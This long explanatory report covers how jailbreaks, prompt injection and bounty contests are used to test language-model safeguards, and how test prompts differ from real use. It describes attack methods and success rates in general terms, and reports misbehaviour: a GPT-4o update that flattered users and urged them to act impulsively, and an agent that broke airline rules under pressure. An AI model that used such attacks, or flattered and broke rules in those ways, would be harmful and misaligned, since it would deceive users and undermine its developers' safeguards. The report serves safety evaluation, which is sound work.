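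That is a considerable advantage, but it comes from expertise, which some of the people who attack a model after release also have. Only the testers have privileged access. The expert also mostly exploited the same weak points that the random attacks had found. Across the ten combinations of model and field for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the expert and random attacks were almost perfectly correlated.

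### Why AISI succeeded where FAR.AI found nothing

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI had broken both. The most important difference is probably that FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance and left out any that change in response to the model's behaviour. Timm and colleagues say these adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. But they say running them on so many requests would have been too expensive.

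FAR.AI spread 1,500 attacks over five fields and several models, while AISI's experts could spend hours on one model and one kind of misuse. FAR.AI tested text answers through the interface that any paying developer can use. AISI's cyber jailbreaks also worked when the model carried out long tasks with tools, where an attacker has more opportunities to steer it. If AISI had the same kind of access to GPT-5.6 as to GPT-5, it could also see why its attacks were failing.

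AISI and FAR.AI also attacked different safeguards. AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its launch, and OpenAI then added mitigations for the attacks AISI reported. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, a few days after OpenAI published the system card. It tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June, after OpenAI had updated that model's safeguards too. Some of AISI's jailbreaks might no longer have worked when FAR.AI ran its tests.

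The results are therefore compatible. FAR.AI's results show that low-effort combinations of known techniques rarely or never work on GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI's show that skilled people who adapt their attacks can break it. Somebody reportedly found a universal cyber jailbreak within weeks of FAR.AI's tests, as AISI's results would lead one to expect.

AISI's times also suggest that $14,200 is too high as a minimum price for an expert, who doesn't need to try random combinations until one works. Even at a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, the six hours AISI spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $3,000. This leaves out the cost of running the model, the years it took to acquire the skill, and any help from privileged access.

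### Using machines to multiply the testers

Developers can also make up for having few testers by automating the search. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI planned to continue the search after launch.

The 200,000 GPU-hours reported for Astra cover only one part of the work and count only the computing used by the model under attack, so the figure is not necessarily a reduction. Later searches may also achieve more per GPU-hour. OpenAI has trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, which improves by repeatedly playing against defending models. OpenAI considers it particularly strong at prompt injection.

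OpenAI's automated search had some of the same privileges as AISI, including access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI reports that the search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and that the company then added mitigations. Jailbreaks known from earlier models, and systematic variations on them, did not produce a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models develop exploits.

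Four private red-teaming companies also attacked Astra's safeguards, and could see which stage had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that unlocked prohibited help and met OpenAI's severity criteria, which include how well the model still works once jailbroken. Less severe jailbreaks could have gone uncounted. OpenAI's account of this red teaming includes no jailbreak tests by AISI, so the result doesn't show that Astra would have withstood AISI's testers, who jailbroke GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

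The best-known figure for Astra's robustness comes from a different test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives results for other subjects too:

| Subject of the jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.5 refused | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |
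| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |

These results are for the models alone, without classifiers or other outside safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, yet FAR.AI found no universal biological jailbreak for the complete product. The classifiers probably explain part of this difference, and the choice of prompts explains some of the rest.

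OpenAI had attacking models write prompts to break its earlier models, which puts the earlier models at a disadvantage when they are compared with Astra. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on their own random 10% of all possible attacks. If a tester keeps only the attacks that break the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one will refuse 90%, so the newer model will look far better even though it is no more robust. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect would be smaller, and Astra's scores are high enough that much of the improvement is probably real. But the difference between 59% and 91.5% doesn't measure how much harder Astra is to break with attacks designed for it.

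A model can also learn to refuse the kinds of attack it saw in training without becoming equally good at refusing others. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data. If Astra refused every cyber prompt from the familiar attacker, its overall score of 91.5% means it refused 83% of those from the unfamiliar one. That would still be well above GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score, and it is better evidence of general robustness. But both attackers were OpenAI's own, and a person might attack in a way that neither had tried.

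OpenAI also used attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation, and counted Astra as successful only if it resisted every attempt in a series. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. These attackers were quite different from the ones in its training, so this test is closer than the fixed set to what happens after release.

An outside test of the complete safeguards shows a smaller improvement. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests models with a mix of high-risk and harmless biology prompts. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% in SecureBio's test, but that the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. SecureBio also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to high-risk prompts varied in how dangerous they were,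 so a missed refusal isn't necessarily a serious failure.

### Attackers can automate too

Attackers can use the same kinds of tools, so one person can now leave a program running overnight instead of trying each idea by hand. FAR.AI used an open-weight model with its refusals bypassed to write many of its harmful requests, and an attacker could use a similar model to write and revise jailbreaks. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find weaknesses in that same system.

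Developers still have some advantages over outsiders. Their programs can read the target model's reasoning and make unlimited attempts, while an outsider's program sees only the answers and may get its accounts banned. Developers can also afford more computing. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would have cost about $1.4 million, which almost no hobbyist could afford, though a state or a large criminal group could.

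More computing power helps only if the program tries the right kinds of attack and can recognise when one succeeds. A grader like FAR.AI's, which misses a quarter of successful attacks, will discard some of the most useful discoveries. And if the developer's attacking models all tend to try similar things, running them for longer may mostly produce variations on the same attacks. An attacker with a much smaller budget can start with an approach that the developer's program never tried.

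## What do public contests and bug bounties add?

Developers can offer prizes to find testing approaches they haven't thought of. They can run a bug bounty, or hold a contest that sets a task and a deadline and rewards whoever does best. Both attract people they wouldn't have hired, who choose their own methods.

Public contests and bug bounties can take place before release. In spring 2025, Anthropic invited jailbreakers to attack classifiers it hadn't yet deployed (Anthropic, 2025). The classifiers ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already public, so the testers didn't need access to an unreleased model. Anthropic also ran a bounty on Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Contest organisers can instead hide the models' names, which allowed one contest with almost 2,000 people to include several unreleased models.

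### Anthropic's two trials

In early 2025, Anthropic published the results of two trials that come closest to an experiment on what a crowd adds. Both tested Constitutional Classifiers, which check users' messages to a model and the model's answers. To train the classifiers, Anthropic writes a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content and has a language model generate examples of each.

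*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty in which invited participants tested a prototype. They looked for one technique that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports got the model to answer all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report got answers to more than five.

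Anthropic then let the public attack a demonstration version for a week. An update to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the method, reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days. One of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another participant's technique borderline universal.

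| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 3–10 February 2025 |
| Participants | About 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242–7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Task | Ten questions on four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Mostly one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader throughout |
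| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 for the first to pass all levels, $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

The public succeeded in a week where selected jailbreakers had failed for two months, but too much changed between the trials to conclude that the public was better at finding jailbreaks. The selected jailbreakers faced a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. A safeguard that refuses that much will also stop many jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly, but the public demonstration seems to have used the revised classifiers, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

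Contestants also had an advantage over real attackers because the grader let them check each answer immediately and try again. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and patched weaknesses.

Chance alone could explain the different outcomes. If people found universal jailbreaks of both systems at the same rate, one every 3,700 hours on average, a bounty of 4,720 hours would still end without one about 28% of the time. That chance ranges from 13% to 42% across the interval for the bounty's hours.

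The demonstration's participants spent about 11 hours each, compared with about 26 for the bounty's, and the bounty's total was probably higher too. So if the crowd had an advantage, it didn't come from working longer. Sharma and colleagues warn that their estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

The bounty did find a serious fault outside the classifiers. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced its success to a deployment error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic reasonably didn't count this as a classifier failure. But an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed, and Anthropic's engineers had missed the error.

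### When experts did better than the bounty

Anthropic has run more bounties since then. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four versions of the classifiers. The researchers count an attack as a high-risk finding if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per million attempts |
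|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production version is the most robust. That may be true, but one finding is weak evidence. If the production version were as weak as the version with 5 findings, 198,000 attempts would still produce one finding or none about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the earliest design, the chance would be about 12%. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

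The version with 5 findings allows a direct comparison between bounty hunters and experts. In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't name these experts, but they thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system.

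A bounty can therefore miss what a few specialists can find, even when it offers tens of thousands of dollars. The specialists may have had more skill, better tools or more patience, but the published account doesn't show which mattered most.

### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge was much larger than Anthropic's trials. It ran on Gray Swan's platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and AISI and several AI companies sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight companies. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated situations, and contestants tried to make them break their instructions, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

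Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and produced more than 62,000 policy violations, or one for every 29 attempts. They got every model to violate policy on every kind of behaviour the organisers had chosen. The prizes totalled $171,800, less than $3 per violation.

Prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while direct requests in the chat succeeded in 5.7%. A developer that tested its model mainly as a chatbot would have underestimated how often it could fail as an agent.

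The organisers found groups of almost identical attacks that worked for at least five behaviours and on at least two models, so the 62,000 violations represent fewer than 62,000 separate weaknesses. With small changes, one template worked for 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

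These rates are high partly because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, so they don't show how easily a newcomer would succeed. The results also show that a developer can benefit from a crowd before release without giving the crowd access to the new model. The developer can collect attacks on older models, including its competitors', and run them privately on the new one.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The organisers measured capability by scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found only a weak tendency for more capable models to resist more attacks. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly more robust. These models are old now, so the attack success rates are weak evidence about current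 ones. But the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a developer's next model will be safer just because it is more capable.

The success rates also depend on the contestants. The organisers added o3 late in the contest, after contestants had been practising on other models for weeks, and warn that this may have inflated its rate.

### A crowd against an automated search

Contests are more useful if people find things that a program would miss. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, as part of a study of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and raised the success rate above 90% for most of them.

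They also held a prompt-injection contest with more than 500 participants. They gave the contestants and an automated search the same 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. The search used a language model to propose changes to an attack, kept the more promising versions and changed those again, for up to 800 queries.

In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, whereas the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this comparison counts all the contestants as one attacker, while the search had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues say the search's results varied a lot between runs and think repeated runs would help considerably. If each run had an independent 31% chance of failing in any scenario, a second run would leave about 10% of the scenarios unbroken. Some failures probably have more lasting causes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

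Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search. The contest therefore provides little evidence that one person is better than a program.

Among the people who tried every scenario, the best one failed at about seven, but someone else solved each of those. Variety seems to be a large part of what the crowd added. The search tried many different strategies, but Nasr and colleagues noticed none that was completely new. The contestants were not told that some models had defences, so they had less information than a well-prepared attacker would.

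### Recruiting the general public

Contests like these mostly attract people who already enjoy breaking AI systems, but other exercises have tried to reach a wider group. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, took turns attacking chatbots from several AI companies. Their tasks included getting the chatbots to make factual errors or give biased answers, and getting past security measures.

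In autumn 2024, the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included a pilot exercise open to any US resident aged 18 or over. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make three language models give harmful advice about food, produce mistaken or nonsensical travel plans, and reveal the endings of films and television programmes.

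An invitation to more than 250 million adults therefore drew about as many people as Anthropic had invited to its bounty. Those who enrolled can't have been a representative sample of users, because they had all chosen to spend their free time testing AI. The organisers selected testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise on office software that October, so the pilot also helped them find talented people without requiring a professional record.

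Kennedy and colleagues argue that a developer's own testers tend to use the developer's categories of harm and overlook harms that users would describe differently. The argument is most convincing for language and culture. An exercise in Singapore tested for bias across nine countries and languages, and few companies have staff who know all of them well. But several of the researchers work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the exercises. The paper also doesn't compare the public's findings with those of professional testers, so it is plausible but not established that the public found different faults.

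### Bounties for biology

Developers can't be as open when a contest or bounty covers a dangerous subject. They vet participants, so fewer people take part, and their confidentiality agreements make it harder to find out the results.

OpenAI had already deployed GPT-5 when it offered a bounty for jailbreaks on biological and chemical risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), applications opened on 25 August and testing began on 16 September. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts.

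OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's desktop coding program. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end on 27 July. The announcement doesn't say whether anybody had won the original prize, so it isn't evidence of whether GPT-5.5 withstood the bounty.

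Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also has no closing date. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and gives participants free access to the company's latest public model with its classifiers. Participants receive a secret set of biology questions and sign a confidentiality agreement that still applies after Anthropic fixes a weakness.

These programmes mostly cover systems that have already been released, so developers can't use them to judge whether a model is ready for launch. They do give people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it privately instead of publishing it.

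### What the prizes reward

Contestants try to win, which doesn't always mean finding the most dangerous weakness. In Anthropic's original bounty, Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded questions until they sounded harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points through their length. The researchers think many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of an unguarded model.

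Nasr and colleagues rewarded short attacks. A successful entry scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one for each challenge won $200. This kept people working on challenges they had already solved, but it also encouraged them to trim a known attack instead of looking for another.

Rewarding only universal jailbreaks can hide partial ones. Willison objected to Anthropic's goal for this reason, and thought that a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The detailed results partly support him, because even the hardest of the ten questions received an acceptable answer in four reports, so the participants collectively got acceptable answers to all ten. An attacker who could collect other people's techniques wouldn't need a universal one.

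Sharma and colleagues still have a good reason to focus on universal jailbreaks. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps and can't easily spot a wrong answer. If a process has ten steps and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. The low chance of getting every answer offers much less protection against someone who already knows most of the steps, because one good answer might be enough.

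Changes in the prizes and questions also make contests hard to compare over time. For the last two versions of its classifiers, Anthropic paid more for universal jailbreaks, paid less for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, and replaced four of the eight questions. Some participants may have stopped submitting partial successes because the smaller prizes no longer justified the effort, which would lower the number of findings even if the classifiers were no better.

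Average pay is low for skilled work. Anthropic's bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour, and its public demonstration paid about $15. A few winners earned far more, while most participants earned little or nothing. People who can charge high fees for security work have little financial reason to take part unless they expect to win.

Some participants may keep their best techniques to themselves. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models may lose its value once one company learns about it and trains against it. Anthropic's terms let it use submissions indefinitely for safety research and model development. A participant might prefer to save a technique for a later contest with a larger prize, and a criminal might prefer to use it. Nobody knows how often this happens, because withheld techniques don't appear in the results.

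Contests also leave out the questions that matter most. Sharma and colleagues had to show their questions to hundreds of people, so they chose ones whose wording wouldn't itself give away dangerous information. Contestants therefore worked with substitutes for the requests Anthropic was most worried about, and a classifier may treat the two differently.

### When nobody wins

A deadline can decide whether a contest finds anything. If Anthropic's demonstration had lasted five days, the company would have reported that nobody had passed all eight levels. It did not announce cash prizes until the third day, and the first success came about three days later.

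When a contest finds no jailbreaks, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the true rate. With no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, the rate could still be as high as one every 1,570 hours or so. The public demonstration's one success in 3,700 hours is well within that limit. For the production version of the classifiers, bounty hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in at least half the usual detail, so the rate could be as high as one every 580 hours. At that rate, if users spent 1,200 hours a week looking for faults, as in the earlier example, and were as skilled as the bounty hunters, they could find about two a week.

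The limit applies only to people like the contestants, with similar tools and incentives. It wouldn't have covered the experts who broke Anthropic's earlier version from outside the bounty. It also holds only if participants spent the recorded hours seriously trying. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whose requests the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time, because some participants may have used their access for other purposes.

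Organisers can learn more from a contest in which nobody breaks the model if they also give the same contestants something they should be able to break. Nasr and colleagues ran their challenges both with and without a defence, and didn't tell contestants which was which. If contestants regularly break the undefended model but never the defended one, the defence is probably the reason. If they break neither, they may have been too few, too unskilled or too poorly paid.

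Partial results are useful even when a contest ends without a winner. It is much more reassuring if nobody gets past the second question than if nine reports contain answers to more than six out of ten. Organisers could also plant a weakness and measure how long contestants take to find it. Anthropic's deployment error accidentally introduced such a weakness, and at least one participant found it.

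## Do testers' prompts resemble what real users do?

More testing only helps if the tests cover what users actually do. A team that tests only short English questions can run ten million of them and learn almost nothing about how the model handles long conversations in Russian. This difference between the mix of cases in the tests and the mix in real use is called distribution mismatch.

A model's overall failure rate is an average of its failure rates for different kinds of use, weighted by how common each kind is. If w is the share of one kind of use and f is the failure rate for that kind, then:

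overall rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

In this invented example, the model behaves in exactly the same way in the tests and in real use, and only the shares differ:

| Kind of use | Failure rate | Share of tests | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 0.1% | 98% | 70% |
| Long personal conversations | 5% | 2% | 30% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Users see failures at about eight times the 0.2% rate measured in the tests. Running a thousand times as many tests with the same mix of prompts would only measure that wrong figure more precisely.

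Testers who know the share of long conversations in real use can reweight their results instead of running new tests. But 1,000 tests with this mix include only 20 long conversations, and there is about a 36% chance that none of them fails. If none does, the reweighted estimate would be about 0.07%, even further from the true rate. Reweighting also can't account for long conversations if the tests include none.

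Tests can also overstate how often a model will fail in real use. OpenAI's content-safety tests for Astra probably do, because they concentrate on requests that earlier models handled badly.

### What people type into chatbots

Developers publish few of their test prompts and hardly any of their users' conversations, so outsiders have to rely on a few public collections. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a website where people could try and compare 25 models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains another million from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the researchers publish what they wrote. The table compares both with an older collection that Anthropic made with crowdworkers to study helpfulness and harmlessness.

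| Collection | Users | Languages | Average prompt length in tokens | Average exchanges per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 143 | 1 | 18.9 | 2.3 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 210,479 | 154 | 69.5 | 2.0 |
| WildChat | 204,736 | 68 | 295.6 | 2.5 |

The crowdworkers wrote much shorter prompts than the public and used only one language, but their conversations had about as many exchanges. WildChat's average prompt length is high partly because a few prompts are extremely long. Its language count is lower than LMSYS-Chat-1M's only because Zhao and colleagues left out rare languages. By their count, LMSYS-Chat-1M has 65. English makes up 53% of the turns in WildChat, followed by Chinese with 13% and Russian with 12%. *ShareChat* (2025), which covers five chatbot platforms, found 95 languages, with Japanese second at 18% of conversations.

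Most conversations in the two older collections are short. In WildChat, more than 60% consist of one question and one answer, and only 3.7% go beyond ten exchanges. The newer *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports longer conversations, with a median of eight turns, which seems to mean about four exchanges. Length also varies with the subject. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about tutoring and health averaged 3.13 turns and those about relationships 2.96, compared with 1.35 for translation. The study also found that people were increasingly using ChatGPT for personal and reflective topics. A test set of single questions therefore leaves out many of the conversations in which a model's influence on someone could build up.

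The intentions behind the prompts differ even more. Testers who attack safeguards nearly always want harmful answers, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 6% of users' turns in WildChat, and 88.5% of those were sexual. Zhao and colleagues also looked for the seven most common jailbreak prompts, many of them exact copies of prompts circulating online, and found that at most 0.6% of users tried one. People who agree to publish their conversations are unlikely to be planning a serious crime, so these logs contain very little about the misuse that worries developers most.

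Prompts that testers write to imitate criminals may not be realistic either. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined two widely used sets of harmful requests and found them full of openly incriminating phrases. It argues that even attackers with little skill rarely talk like that. Its word counts support the finding about test prompts better than the claim about attackers, because they include no prompts from real criminals. But if that claim is right, a model could score well by reacting to alarming words and still help an attacker who avoids them.

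The public logs are a biased sample of use. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, about 62% began with a request for writing help, while most questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M were about software. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and one of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Many visitors to the LMSYS website came to test the models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that they tended to put adversarial and explicit prompts early in a conversation. Automated traffic is another problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a larger version of WildChat but dropped everything from September 2024 onwards, because huge spikes in the later data suggested that much of the activity wasn't real conversation.

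### What testers are told to look for

The instructions red-teamers receive shape the prompts they write. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single open-ended line to several hundred words of rules and strategies.

To test how much this matters, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises and wrote nine versions of each. Each version asked for one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or harm to a person's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. A language model followed each of the 45 versions to write 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

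Instructions that included examples led to successful attacks 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm led to successful attacks less often than those that didn't (15.1% compared with 18.7%). These two comparisons are less reliable than the rest because the examples and definitions came with the original texts, which also differed in other ways. The most effective level of detail depended on the type of harm. Against one well-guarded model, broad requests for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and narrower ones about 5%, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best overall.

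Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds that an attack succeeded by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model by a factor of 1.31. For an attack that succeeds 17% of the time, these factors would raise the success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Both factors are rough estimates because the study had only three kinds of harm and five targets. The attackers were language models, and human attackers might follow their own hunches whatever the instructions say.

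A shift of three or four percentage points is modest, but it understates the problem, because the instructions also determine which faults testers look for. A team that spends two weeks testing how a model handles violence and weapons may write an excellent report on both and never notice that the model agrees with everything its users say.

### Simulated users

Developers often use a second language model to play the customer, especially when they test agents. Simulated customers are cheap, but they don't behave much like real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared 4,000 real customer-service conversations with 1,000 simulated ones. Real customers wrote a median of 19 words, while simulated customers wrote 111. Nearly a quarter of the real customers sent only one message, and a quarter of the simulated ones continued to the eight-message limit. *PRISM-X* (2026) gave its simulator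 profiles of real participants and still found significant differences between the simulated and real participants on all six aspects of conversational behaviour it measured.

Automated quality scores may not show whether simulated users behave like real ones. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model rated simulated users higher than the reference dialogues (0.851 versus 0.772), partly because the simulated conversations were longer and their users more cooperative.

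Cooperative users can make an agent look safer than it is. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) gave an airline customer-service agent 20 requests that its rules forbade, four times each. GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. The agent broke the rules in 42.5% of attempts when the customer had no strategy and in 70.0% when the customer planned around the rules. The strategic customer had the airline's full policy, which a real customer might not have. Most customers aren't trying to cheat, so the lower rate may still be closer to what an airline would ordinarily see from forbidden requests.

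### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-documented fault to appear in ordinary use is the sycophancy of the GPT-4o version that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how that version passed the company's tests.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the user ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

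The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, thought this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company released the new version because of the positive response from users.

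OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published soon afterwards.

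The A/B test used real users' own questions, so there was no obvious mismatch between its prompts and ordinary use. Its weakness was that it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used to help train the model, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. A larger A/B test would have given stronger evidence that users liked the model. The flattery was common enough to detect without 500 million users. A few experts had sensed something odd, and a simple test for sycophancy would probably have caught it.

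Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers. OpenAI agrees that it should have paid the testers more attention. This is easier to say in hindsight, because testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless. To act on such doubts, a company needs a way to check them, such as asking the testers for examples and counting how often the same thing happens.

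OpenAI says people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a main focus of its safety work. It also admits that it relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with the model change over time. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to a response that calls quitting their job brave, then regret quitting a month later.

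OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with behaviour or personality, even if the evidence for them is indirect and A/B results look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates.

### Testing on real conversations

The most direct way to get realistic prompts is to take them from users. OpenAI already did this for its Challenging Prompts tests, which use real requests that had previously led a model to misbehave. Selecting requests this way makes them unrepresentative of what users usually ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's alternative, which starts from a random sample.

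OpenAI takes conversations that users had with the current model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders measure how often these replies show each known kind of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. OpenAI uses the measured rates as its forecast, then runs the same graders on real traffic after release and compares the two sets of rates.

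OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

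The forecasts were good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7. It was less impressive at forecasting the rates themselves. The table shows how often it came closer than two simpler forecasts for GPT-5.4:

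| Simpler forecast | All kinds | Rate changed by 1.5× or more | Rate changed by less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Same rate as the previous model | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

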